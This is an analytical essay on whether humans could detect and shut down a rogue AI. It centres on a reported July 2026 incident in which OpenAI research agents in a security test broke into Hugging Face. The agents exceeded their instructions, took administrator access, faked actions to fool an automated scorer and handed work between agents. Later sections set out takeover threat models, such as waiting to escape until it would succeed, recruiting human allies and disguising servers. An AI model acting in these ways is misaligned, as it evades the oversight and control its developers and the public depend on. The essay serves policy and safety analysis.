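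Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. Both are AI safety groups. OpenAI let the three study the agents' records at its offices for six days. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

The agents found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and began extracting data from the company's servers early the next morning. By that afternoon they were running commands there. They started with access to one machine and in under 13 hours had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They also downloaded private code and test data.

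At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they think an outside process probably ended them, so the biggest setback to the attack may have been an accident.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of a language model that sorts through its security alerts, and locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described the attacker as an autonomous AI system but said the company didn't know which model was behind it.

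OpenAI didn't know either. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Meanwhile, its agents had turned to OpenAI's own research systems, and on 19 July an alert about that activity led to an investigation. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face confirmed that its attacker had taken some of those credentials. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

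OpenAI lists credentials, code and data among what its agents took, but not model parameters. The agents controlled machines at Hugging Face by sending them instructions from a model running elsewhere, much as Guan and colleagues' worm controlled machines without GPUs. The agents' model stayed on OpenAI's hardware, so OpenAI could still switch it off, and did. The incident therefore falls short of the first premise of Argument A. It is harder to judge how close the agents came to meeting it, because on 19 July they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and reached credentials for its cloud systems.

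### Where the time went

| Stage | Start and end | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection by Hugging Face | First data extracted, 11 July, to lockout, 13 July | About 2 days |
| Detection by OpenAI | Agents reach the internet, 8 July, to the alert that led to the shutdown, 19 July | 11 days |
| Attribution | Lockout, 13 July, to OpenAI finding the connection, 20 July | 7 days |
| Decision | Alert, 19 July, to OpenAI stopping the tests, 19–20 July | About a day or less |
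| Execution | First containment measures, 20 July, to shutdown of the last known version, 29 July | 9 days |

These stages overlap, so their lengths can't be added to get a total. Counting from 8 July also makes OpenAI's response look faster than it was. An internal team had already seen agents using a message board and getting onto the internet in late May, about 55 days before OpenAI traced the break-in to its own agents.

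OpenAI had software that could have detected the agents' behavior sooner by reading the reasoning that models write as they work. The company used it on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate afterwards, knowing what to look for, but it is believable because the agents wrote quite openly about their plans in their reasoning.

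Hugging Face's delay may simply have happened because the agents did most of their work over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

Detection gets harder if agents interfere with the records people rely on. Wijk and colleagues found faked actions in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. All of these were small, obvious tests, meant to fool the automated scorer, not people. But the investigators relied mainly on the same records, so they can't rule out having missed more careful fakes.

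Attribution was slow mainly because each company had only part of the evidence. Hugging Face could see the attack but not who was behind it, while OpenAI had the agents' records but didn't know to search them for activity involving Hugging Face. A smaller obstacle was that the safeguards on commercial AI models blocked Hugging Face's requests to analyse the attack, because the logs resembled an attack themselves. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own machines, which helped it work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours.

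OpenAI had already passed up two chances to stop the tests before it made the decision that looks quick in the table. On 27 June, 23 days before OpenAI found the connection, a security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. The staff on call traced the scanning to ExploitGym and advised that the tests didn't need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the server they were using for messages, and responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The responders rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the message board, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The agents had a new board running the next day.

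Somebody at OpenAI had noticed the message board in May, but the leaders of that response, who could have acted on it in July, didn't know about it or understand what it meant. *T* runs until someone who can act on the information has it, which can be much later than when the first person notices.

The shutdown took over a week even though OpenAI owned the machines. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and shut down hundreds of storage areas they had used for messages. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, but it later found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July. It kept the parameters, encrypted and in restricted storage. If one company can overlook a running model on its own machines, a search across many companies will probably miss some too.

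Stopping the agents also didn't undo what they had done. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes this episode. Ending one agent's run did little to stop the project, because agents also passed on their work deliberately. The agent that started the main message board gave its notes to a newer agent with the same task and more time left to run.

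OpenAI has since introduced a stricter rule, under which staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That limit is shorter than the 54 minutes Palisade's agents needed on average to make a copy, and staff no longer have to finish attribution before acting. But the rule applies only after monitoring raises an alert. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown automatically.

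### Loss of control or too much zeal?

OpenAI's first explanation, in its statement of 21 July, was that the agents were "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym (OpenAI, 2026). A reader commenting on Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* similarly suggests that hiding information and influencing an evaluator may simply be useful ways to complete a task.

There is good evidence for this reading. Tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 22% of the tests but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden data for any task, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn about the scorer.

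Training seems to have encouraged this behaviour. OpenAI found that models had sometimes earned rewards for getting around the limits of their tasks, and that they did so more often as one training run went on. It also found that agents in ExploitGym attacked outside infrastructure over 100 times less often when OpenAI gave them the instructions and harness that customers get.

The case for calling this a loss of control is that the agents knew they were exceeding their instructions and did it anyway. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. A few refused because they judged the attack unethical. One agent paused over whether it had permission, then continued after another agent told it to go ahead. Some agents put their own tasks at risk to gather information for the others, which is hard to explain as excessive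 devotion to an assigned task.

Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, says the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier. She thinks agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company within another six months. In her scenario, they would recruit newer models and weaken the monitoring while people handed over more and more of the company's work. But seizing power, unlike cheating on a test, involves goals that these agents did not show, and a percentage can't really measure how close they came to it.

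Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* emphasizes the company's role, and the missed alerts support that view. But better management would have been a way to control the agents, so blaming poor management doesn't imply that the agents were under control.

The two readings are compatible. The agents did it because they were pursuing a task overzealously, and OpenAI had lost control of them while they did. OpenAI could have shut them down at any time, but for at least 11 days it didn't know it needed to.

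The incident offers little evidence that the agents would have resisted being switched off. OpenAI describes no attempt by the agents to prevent their shutdown. Some agents that lost access to Hugging Face decided to wait for it to come back, and others agreed to experiments that could end their own runs. An agent that will give up its own run for a shared project isn't trying to preserve itself, though it might still resist an attempt to end the project.

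Other developers had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed four cases between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models discounted signs that the systems were real, though Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they did. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

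### What METR had warned about

Two months before the incident, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had warned about the agents that leading AI companies were using internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) restates that report's main finding, that these agents "plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal 'rogue deployment'", meaning a group of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge. The finding about motive is important because most earlier evidence about self-replication concerned only ability.

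METR did not think the agents could take over. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that METR found the agents lacked the judgement and reliability to keep a rogue deployment going through a serious investigation. METR also warned that the agents' means, motive and opportunity could all increase significantly in the following months.

The Hugging Face incident fits this assessment fairly well. OpenAI had launched the agents itself and knew they were running, so it wasn't quite a rogue deployment, but the agents carried on a large project without OpenAI's knowledge. The project ended soon after OpenAI investigated seriously. The difficulty is deciding what counts as "serious", because OpenAI also investigated on 27 June and 5 July, and both times the tests continued or soon resumed.

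### Rehearsals

Governments would face the same four stages with less information. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times. Participants played the US president's most senior national security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and had to recommend a response.

They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI system. A government that suspects another country might threaten it or retaliate, but it would need that country's help to hunt down a rogue system with copies there. Guessing wrong could therefore do more damage than taking longer to identify who is responsible. After Hugging Face was attacked, it took a week to learn that the source was an American company, which was keen to cooperate.

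Many participants also thought that an effective response to a rogue system might be nearly impossible. Smith and colleagues say this was because of how far the agents had already spread in the scenario. RAND wrote the scenario, so this finding deserves less weight than the one about attribution, which depends less on how far the agents had spread. The participants wanted faster AI and cyber analysis, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed plan before any crisis.

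In one session of a tabletop game based on *AI 2027*, a scenario about companies losing control of increasingly automated AI research, the players unplugged the servers and still lost. This is weak evidence that a real shutdown would fail, because whoever designs or runs the game decides how capable the AI is, whether it has copies elsewhere and what happens when people cut the power. Unplugging the servers will fail if they assume the AI has prepared for it, but the players could win the same session if they assume its parameters are all in one building.

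Games are better at showing how people behave under pressure, and particularly which facts they ask for before they will act.

### Why people might hesitate

Someone who receives an alert has to weigh the harm of waiting against the cost of stopping. Let *p* be the probability that the alert is real, *L* the harm that stopping now would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of stopping. Stopping is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than *C*, which means *p* must be greater than *C*/*L*. If a shutdown costs $10 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm, it is justified when the chance that the alert is real is more than 1%.

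The company may have a higher threshold if other people would suffer most of the harm. If it expects to bear only a tenth of the $1 billion, its threshold is 10%. It would then keep the system running if the real probability were 5%, even though shutting it down would be better for the public.

False alarms make this worse. Suppose a company runs a million agent tasks a day, of which ten are dangerous. Its monitor catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless tasks. It then raises about 1,000 false alerts a day, and fewer than 1% of its alerts are real. Staff who investigate hundreds of alerts and find nothing will expect the next one to be false too. This is a good reason to begin with measures that disrupt little, such as pausing one agent, because a low *C* makes it sensible to act even on a weak alert.

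Money doesn't explain OpenAI's missed chances, though. Stopping an internal test in June would have cost very little, but the staff on call saw no need to. They seem to have underestimated *p* or *L*. People can keep a dangerous system running just because they misread the evidence, even when little money is at stake.

Revenue would matter more in a decision to shut down a product on sale. After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a major stage of training, on the latest models it planned to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. It says this caused significant costs and delays, so companies can sometimes accept a loss. But the model OpenAI locked away was a research prototype with no customers, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a smaller part in the attack, remained on sale with its usual safeguards. Keeping it on sale may well have been reasonable,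 but the incident didn't test whether OpenAI would withdraw a product that earned it money.

Customers' dependence also raises *C*. If a hospital or a bank relies on a model, switching it off causes certain harm now to prevent uncertain harm later. The people investigating the model may depend on it too. Wijk and colleagues had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating. Shutting that model down in an emergency would have taken away their main tool.

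Competition adds another reason to wait. A company that stops alone may lose customers to rivals whose systems are no safer, and its executives can tell themselves that stopping does no good if someone else builds the same thing a few months later. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open-weight ones, to match the abilities its agents showed soon. This reason for waiting is weakest when a system is already misbehaving, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make that system less dangerous.

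The people who decide may also get bad advice, possibly from AI. Wijk and colleagues found that their analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. One described an attempt to alter Hugging Face's private code without making clear that the attempt was malicious and deceptive. A second agent, asked to review the case, thought the first might have made the attempt sound too worrying. The investigators saw no sign of deliberate lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed it. An executive who relied on such summaries could conclude that no shutdown was necessary, even if no system had tried to persuade anyone. A superintelligence might mislead the executive deliberately, and far more skilfully.

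Finally, people with the legal power to stop an AI system may be unable to make their decision last if others oppose it. OpenAI's board had the legal power to remove the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so on 17 November 2023. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered them jobs. Within five days the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats.

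Altman's firing in 2023 shows how employees and investors might resist an unpopular shutdown, but the comparison is imperfect. The directors gave the public very little explanation, whereas people shutting down a dangerous system might have clear evidence to show. Altman could also negotiate after losing his job. A model can't do that once every copy has stopped running, although its users and the company's shareholders could still campaign to bring it back. And nobody was trying to switch off a model. A closer parallel would be a board withdrawing the company's best-selling product, which would probably provoke at least as much opposition if the evidence for withdrawing it was disputed.

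### Would a visible incident unite governments?

Many of these obstacles might disappear after an incident that nobody could ignore. *L* would be obvious, rivals would face the same public pressure, and governments that had argued over hypothetical risks would have a common enemy. On this view, a rogue system could succeed only if it stayed hidden until it was too strong to stop, because its first open attack would turn the world against it.

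The events of July give this view some support. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that bipartisan sponsors introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and named the incident as an example. Hugging Face and OpenAI shared evidence as soon as they realised they were investigating the same incident, which OpenAI called a "warning shot".

So far, though, the unity has been limited. Congress hasn't passed the bill, and the British government rejected a kill switch in September, when the incident was already well known. Nobody died and the damage was modest, so this was a weak test. A rogue system that shut down hospitals in several countries would surely produce a much stronger reaction.

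Governments would have to agree that an AI system was to blame. RAND's participants disagreed about what to do while they didn't know who was responsible, and a system that could make its attack look like another country's might set governments against one another. A shared response would also take time to organise, so it would help with the current incident only if copies were spreading slowly or governments had agreed in advance on what each would do. It could still do a great deal to prevent the next incident.

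## Why a much smarter opponent is expected to win

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents discussed their plans openly and ran on machines that the company could switch off. Argument B is about a system that would be much harder to catch or stop. The argument depends most on the premises that a way around people's countermeasures exists and that the system finds it before people act. The evidence for both premises has to be indirect, and supporters usually start with examples from chess.

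### Predicting the winner but not the moves

If an amateur plays the world chess champion, a spectator can be almost certain that the champion will win without being able to predict the champion's moves. A spectator who could predict them all would play as well as the champion. People who expect a superintelligence to escape human control therefore think it is unfair to ask them exactly how it would do so. If they could work out its plan, people could block that plan, so the system would presumably choose another.

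Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings, which depend on past results. If a player's rating is *D* points higher than the opponent's, the player's expected score is

*E* = 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. A gap of 200 points gives 76%, 400 points gives 91% and 800 points gives 99%. According to *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, the chess program Stockfish has a rating of about 3,700, while the highest rating any person has reached is 2,882. That gap gives Stockfish an expected score of about 99%. The same post argues that Stockfish does not understand every position better than every person, but wins anyway.

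Giannandrea objected that a machine would face billions of people who cooperate. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* points out that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, could easily beat the whole world working as a team. But chess is a poor test of cooperation because a team has only one move to choose at a time, while people searching for copies of an AI or repairing a power grid can divide up the work.

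### One way out and many ways to fail

People trying to confine an AI system have to block every way out, because the system needs only one. Suppose there are 200 possible ways out, and people have a 99% chance of having blocked each one, independently of the others. The chance that they have blocked all 200 is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%. A much smarter system might also find routes that nobody had thought of, perhaps including some that rely on unplanned physical effects in the hardware.

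This calculation treats the routes separately, but one barrier can close many of them. Adding an independent layer that stops nine out of ten escapes would raise the chance of blocking every route from 13% to 82%. Turning off the machine closes every route that needs it to be running. Keeping the layers independent is difficult, as with the ladder of shutdown measures.

The system also has to succeed at every stage of its plan. It might need to get out, find hardware, earn money and stay hidden, and people could stop it at any of these stages. If a plan has ten stages and each has a 90% chance of success, the whole plan has about a 35% chance. But if the system can retry each failed stage once without anyone noticing, each stage's chance rises to 99% and the whole plan's to about 90%. The system's advantage therefore depends heavily on whether people notice failed attempts.

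The system loses some of that advantage once it has escaped and is hiding. It then has to conceal every trace of its activity, while an investigator may need only one clue to start tracking it down.

### Behaving well until shutdown would fail

An AI system has a reason to behave well for as long as it expects that misbehaving would get it shut down. Holden Karnofsky's *AI could defeat all of us combined* compares this to a revolution. People who want to overthrow a government mostly avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail, then start fighting quickly when they see a chance to win together. Karnofsky expects some warning signs from AI systems, but doubts that people would have time to act on them.

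If this is right, good behaviour is weak evidence of safety. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is waiting for an opportunity, and that such a system would pass a safety test 99% of the time. If the system passes one test, the chance that it is waiting falls only to 9.9%. Passing 100 independent tests would reduce that chance to about 4%. But a system that could tell tests from real opportunities might never fail a test.

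Waiting is also risky for the system. Suppose it has a 20% chance of escaping now and expects an 80% chance in a year. If it thinks its developer is 50% likely to replace or retrain it before then, waiting gives it a 40% chance, so it should wait. If it thinks the likelihood is 80%, waiting gives it only a 16% chance, so it should try now. Developers often replace their leading models within a year, so some systems might try to escape early and fail visibly. People would still have to understand what they saw, and at OpenAI the tests twice continued or resumed after staff had investigated warning signs.

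### Chess with pieces missing

In a conflict with an AI system, people would start with far more resources. There are about eight billion people, and they own the power stations, factories and weapons. The closest equivalent in chess is an odds game, in which the stronger player starts without some of the usual pieces.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, has versions for odds games. Three articles on the project's website report their results against strong players: *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs these versions, reports other results in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) and in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

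| Leela's handicap | Human opponent | Human's time | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | David Navara, March 2024 | Mostly 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| A knight | Awonder Liang, December 2024 | Fast games, including 10 at 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | 9.5 of 14 (68%) |
| A knight | Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | 60 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | 3.5 of 8 (44%) |
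| A knight | Fabiano Caruana, January 2025 | 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | 8.5 of 9 (94%) |
| A rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | 9.5 of 14 (68%) |
| A rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | 22 of 31 (71%) |
| A queen, in return for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, March 2026 | 3 minutes plus 1 second a move | 14 of 34 (41%) |

Caruana was the world's second-highest-rated player when he lost. The players in Jerusalem were weaker, with an average rating of 2,166, but they had plenty of time, while Leela moved quickly and played up to 12 games at once on one GPU. Stockfish later rated the accuracy of their moves, and every winner scored at least 97%. An extra rook is normally enough for an easy win, but these players had to play almost perfectly to win with one.

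The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that when its engine starts without a rook, people play about 600 rating points better in long games than in three-minute games. If conflict with an AI system is similar, people's resources will help them much more when they have time to decide how to use them than in an emergency that lasts an hour.

Experience with the handicap also matters. Navara beat Leela easily, but Liang, who had almost the same rating, lost to it nine months later, after its developers had trained a network specially for odds games. A rogue system couldn't practise taking over the world in the same way, although it could practise parts of it, such as breaking into copies of common software.

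A much weaker player can still win with a big enough head start in pieces. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, who is rated only about 1,100, describes playing the chess engine Stockfish. titotal won about 2% of games with an extra rook, 50% with two extra bishops and 90% with an extra queen. A reader of the LessWrong version objected that Stockfish plays badly when it is far behind because it chooses moves as if its opponent will play perfectly. Versions of the Leela engine made for odds games account for human mistakes. Against them, a person now needs to be close to an international master to break even in three-minute games with an extra queen.

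Nobody knows how many chess pieces humanity's head start is worth. The chess comparison overstates it in one way, because pieces can't change sides, whereas an AI system could hire people, take over computers or persuade a government to protect it. Many companies are also voluntarily giving AI systems resources, so the head start may be smaller by the time a conflict begins. The comparison understates the head start in other ways. Unlike chess players, people could act without waiting for a turn, try to switch off their opponent, use many kinds of force at once and bring in other AI systems. A superintelligence confined to one machine in a locked building, with no outside help, would have a much larger handicap than a missing queen.

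### Winning by numbers

Karnofsky argues that AI systems of only human ability could outnumber people and win. He calculates from an estimate by Ajeya Cotra that the computing power used to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies for about a year. That many copies would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population and more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google. They could earn money to rent more hardware, and could look for ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

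Karnofsky's numbers are high for today's hardware, but not absurdly so. If each copy of a model the size of Kimi K3 needs about 20 GPUs, then the data-centre GPUs that Guan and colleagues estimate Nvidia shipped in four years could hold 750,000 to a million copies. If each copy worked on 32 tasks at once, together they could work on 24 to 32 million tasks, using every one of those GPUs. That is roughly a tenth of Karnofsky's figure, but he was imagining a system built around 2036, when there should be much more hardware.

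These copies would begin on servers owned by companies that could unplug them, and Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the copies. He suggests they could get human allies to rent property and servers, or make a company's servers appear to be doing their normal work. The authorities could struggle to recognise a base that officially belonged to a person. If it grew strong enough, they might hesitate to attack it even after they recognised it.

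His argument depends on the copies cooperating against people. They would have the same parameters, which makes cooperation easier, but different tasks and information. The Hugging Face attack shows that hundreds of agents can join an unauthorised project that few of them started, and that some will refuse. A rebellion of millions would be harder to keep secret, because any copy that reported it to people could ruin it.

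### Conquistadors and ants

Small groups have sometimes defeated much larger ones. Hernán Cortés arrived in Mexico in 1519 with several hundred Spaniards, and two years later the Aztec capital fell. Francisco Pizarro had fewer than 200 men when he captured the Inca emperor in 1532. Supporters of Argument B sometimes cite these cases as evidence that a small, better-organised force can take control of a civilisation by seizing a few important positions.

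The Spaniards weren't more intelligent than the people they conquered. They had steel weapons and horses, and smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec population. Cortés also had tens of thousands of local allies, mostly from peoples who resented Aztec rule. In 1520 the Aztecs drove him out of their capital and killed many of his men, and he might well have lost the war if his allies in Tlaxcala hadn't taken him in. Pizarro arrived after an Inca civil war. These examples also leave out expeditions that failed, such as the one in which Pánfilo de Narváez took about 300 men into the interior of Florida in 1528 and only four of them survived.

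The conquests are therefore poor evidence that intelligence wins wars, but much better evidence that an outsider can find allies in a divided society. An AI system that offered money or military help to one side of a human conflict might not have to fight humanity as a whole.

A comparison with animals comes closer to the gap in intelligence that Argument B assumes. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that a superintelligence would have options people could never have thought of. He can't give an example, since any option he thought of would be one a person can think of. Instead, he imagines humans whose goal is to satisfy ants. The humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters to kill. The ants couldn't have foreseen this, and nobody could explain an anteater farm to them afterwards.

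Conitzer is writing about giving a system good instructions, not about stopping it, and he admits that ants never had the chance to shape people. This difference is crucial for shutdown, because ants didn't design humans, can't inspect their brains and don't control their food. People would have all these advantages over an AI system, at least at first. Being much smarter also doesn't guarantee complete victory. People still struggle to get rid of rats, though rats have never stopped them from building a city.

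### A theorem about all programs

The press sometimes presents a mathematical result from *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) as proof that nobody can control a superintelligence. The paper uses the halting problem, which asks whether a computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer this correctly for every program. If somebody built a supposedly perfect checker, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker would be wrong about that program whatever it answered.

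Alfonseca and colleagues then show that a perfect test for harm would solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program *T* and its input *I*.
2. Write a new program that runs *T* on *I* in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful if *T* stops.
3. The new program harms people if, and only if, *T* stops.
4. A perfect test for harm, applied to the new program, would therefore reveal whether *T* stops. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program, so there can be no such test.

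To apply this to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program. They conclude that no procedure can always decide correctly whether to let such a machine act.

The proof in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* is correct, but it shows much less than the title claims. It shows that every test for harmful programs gets at least one program wrong or never gives an answer for it. It does not show that any single program is one that every test gets wrong. For any one program with a given input, either a test that always answers "harmful" or a test that always answers "harmless" is right, and people may be able to find out which. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), by researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, makes a similar point. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement,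 but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Yampolskiy, who is very pessimistic about control, also notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the proof covers only arbitrary programs.

CSER's researchers add that engineers could build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs. This is difficult, since today's agents are useful largely because they write and run their own code, but people can restrict that code. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues suggest building systems from parts with proven properties and forcing them to stop after a fixed number of steps. A checker can also reject every program it can't prove safe, although it will then reject some harmless ones.

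Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives the example of a program that looks for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes and opens a safe if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, a famous open problem, is true. Setting a time limit makes every program checkable, but checking some of them takes almost as long as the limit itself. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes that no checker can always be right, judge every case and be fast enough to use, all at the same time.

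In simulations of 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that these difficulties are "adversarial rather than typical". That is reassuring about ordinary software but less so about a superintelligence, which might deliberately write code that people can't check. Still, people don't need to predict what a program will do to stop it, because cutting the power works equally well on a program that would otherwise run forever.

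Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate tests are possible and might leave only a small risk of error. In the 2016 version of *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, they note that people already use billions of programs without any guarantee of safety. They doubt that people would be justified in trusting a superintelligence in the same way, but their theorem doesn't settle that.

### Where more intelligence might not help

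A superintelligence might win with plans that people understand. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* notes that AlphaZero's play mostly matched human chess theory. It rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries and found no secret shortcut to winning. If the physical world is similar, extra intelligence may help less and less after a certain point, and a superintelligence may find fewer surprising tricks than its supporters expect. But AlphaZero still easily beats human players, because a slightly better choice on every move adds up.

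Heninger and Johnson object in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* that chaos may also make some things impossible to predict. In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny errors grow exponentially. If errors double every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days. Heninger and Johnson think parts of human behaviour may be unpredictable for the same reason, which would make people harder to manipulate over long periods.

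Several readers replied that a system doesn't need to predict events if it can steer them. A skilled pinball player can't calculate the ball's whole path, but keeps it where the flippers can reach it. One reader of the newsletter Understanding AI cited experimental fusion reactors, which control a chaotic plasma with very fast corrections. This is a good reply, but steering by correction requires constant contact, which helps people who want to shut a system down. A system that loses its network connection will gradually lose its influence over outside events.

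Experiments are another limit, because thinking faster doesn't make cells grow faster. If waiting for experiments takes up 20% of a project, even infinitely fast thinking can make the project at most five times faster. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. That may be possible, but the superintelligence wouldn't yet know the theory was true, because three frames of a falling apple can't distinguish general relativity from Newton's theory.

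A smart system could reduce the delay by running many experiments at once, simulating some of them, and making better use of published results. It could also choose a plan that needs no new science, such as stealing passwords or hiring people. This objection is therefore strongest against scenarios in which the system quickly invents new weapons or machines, and much weaker against escape over the internet.

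The defenders would have AI systems too. Another reader of Understanding AI argued that people use many competing models, so a model that misbehaved could be replaced by a rival, and other models could help catch it. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power between AI systems won't protect people if the systems cooperate with one another. Cooperation between models from rival companies seems less likely than cooperation between copies of one model, but people can't assume it won't happen.

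Even loyal AI defenders might be weaker than the system they were trying to stop. As a rough guide, the Elo formula gives a defender rated 400 points lower an expected score of only 9% on equal terms. But the defender could have entire data centres, access to the other system's parameters and help from the police, which would make the contest more like one of Leela's odds games. The defence would be weakest if a developer's newest system were far ahead of every other and the developer had also put it in charge of security.

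### Solutions that experts had missed

Recent mathematics gives Argument B some of its best evidence that solutions can exist where experts haven't found them. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes a collection of results that OpenAI published in October 2026. The company had given an internal model about 4,000 problems, and the model produced more than 700 manuscripts. The accompanying catalogue of formal versions, which OpenAI marked as unchecked, includes a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Where the proofs are right, the model found solutions that many very intelligent people had missed.

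But mathematics is an easier setting than conflict. If a proof is written in a formal language, a computer can check it with near certainty and little computation. The model can fail thousands of times without harm to itself, and the problem doesn't change while the model works on it. In a conflict, an opponent may notice the first failure and respond. Important facts may be hidden, and it might not be clear for weeks whether a step has worked.

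Breaking into computers falls between mathematics and tasks such as persuading a minister or hiding a data centre, which a system has no comparable way to test. Kang and Kim point out that a program for finding security weaknesses can work much like one for finding proofs, with a model suggesting possibilities and a computer testing them. A system with its own copy of the target's software can practise in private. The evidence from mathematics therefore makes a superintelligence's escape from a computer system more believable than its success at everything that came afterwards.

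Kang and Kim's title refers to a difference between these tasks and proving safety. One working attack shows that a system is insecure, but no number of failed attacks shows that it is secure. A better search finds more weaknesses but still can't show that none remain. This is a problem for defenders, but also for the rogue system, which can't be sure that nobody will catch it even if it finds no flaws in its plan.

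### Does "smart enough to win" assume the answer?

Supporters of Argument B can answer almost any objection by saying that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way around it. If "sufficiently intelligent" means intelligent enough to win, this is true by definition and doesn't show whether such a system could exist. If it means far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, supporters still have to show that this is enough to win a conflict in which people start with nearly all the physical resources.

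The chess argument avoids this problem because ratings come from games that people have actually played, so Stockfish's rating could have turned out lower. Nobody has a comparable rating for AI systems against humanity. A chess engine that can beat everyone alive can still be unable to send an email, because skill in one contest doesn't automatically transfer to another.

Researchers could measure some of this by running odds games in computer security, giving the defenders more machines, staff or warning and recording how much of each it takes to stop a stronger attacker. Repeating the tests as models improved would show whether defenders needed a larger advantage. But results from moderately capable systems might not apply to a superintelligence, and a system could lose on purpose to hide its abilities.

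## Physical effects that designers did not plan for

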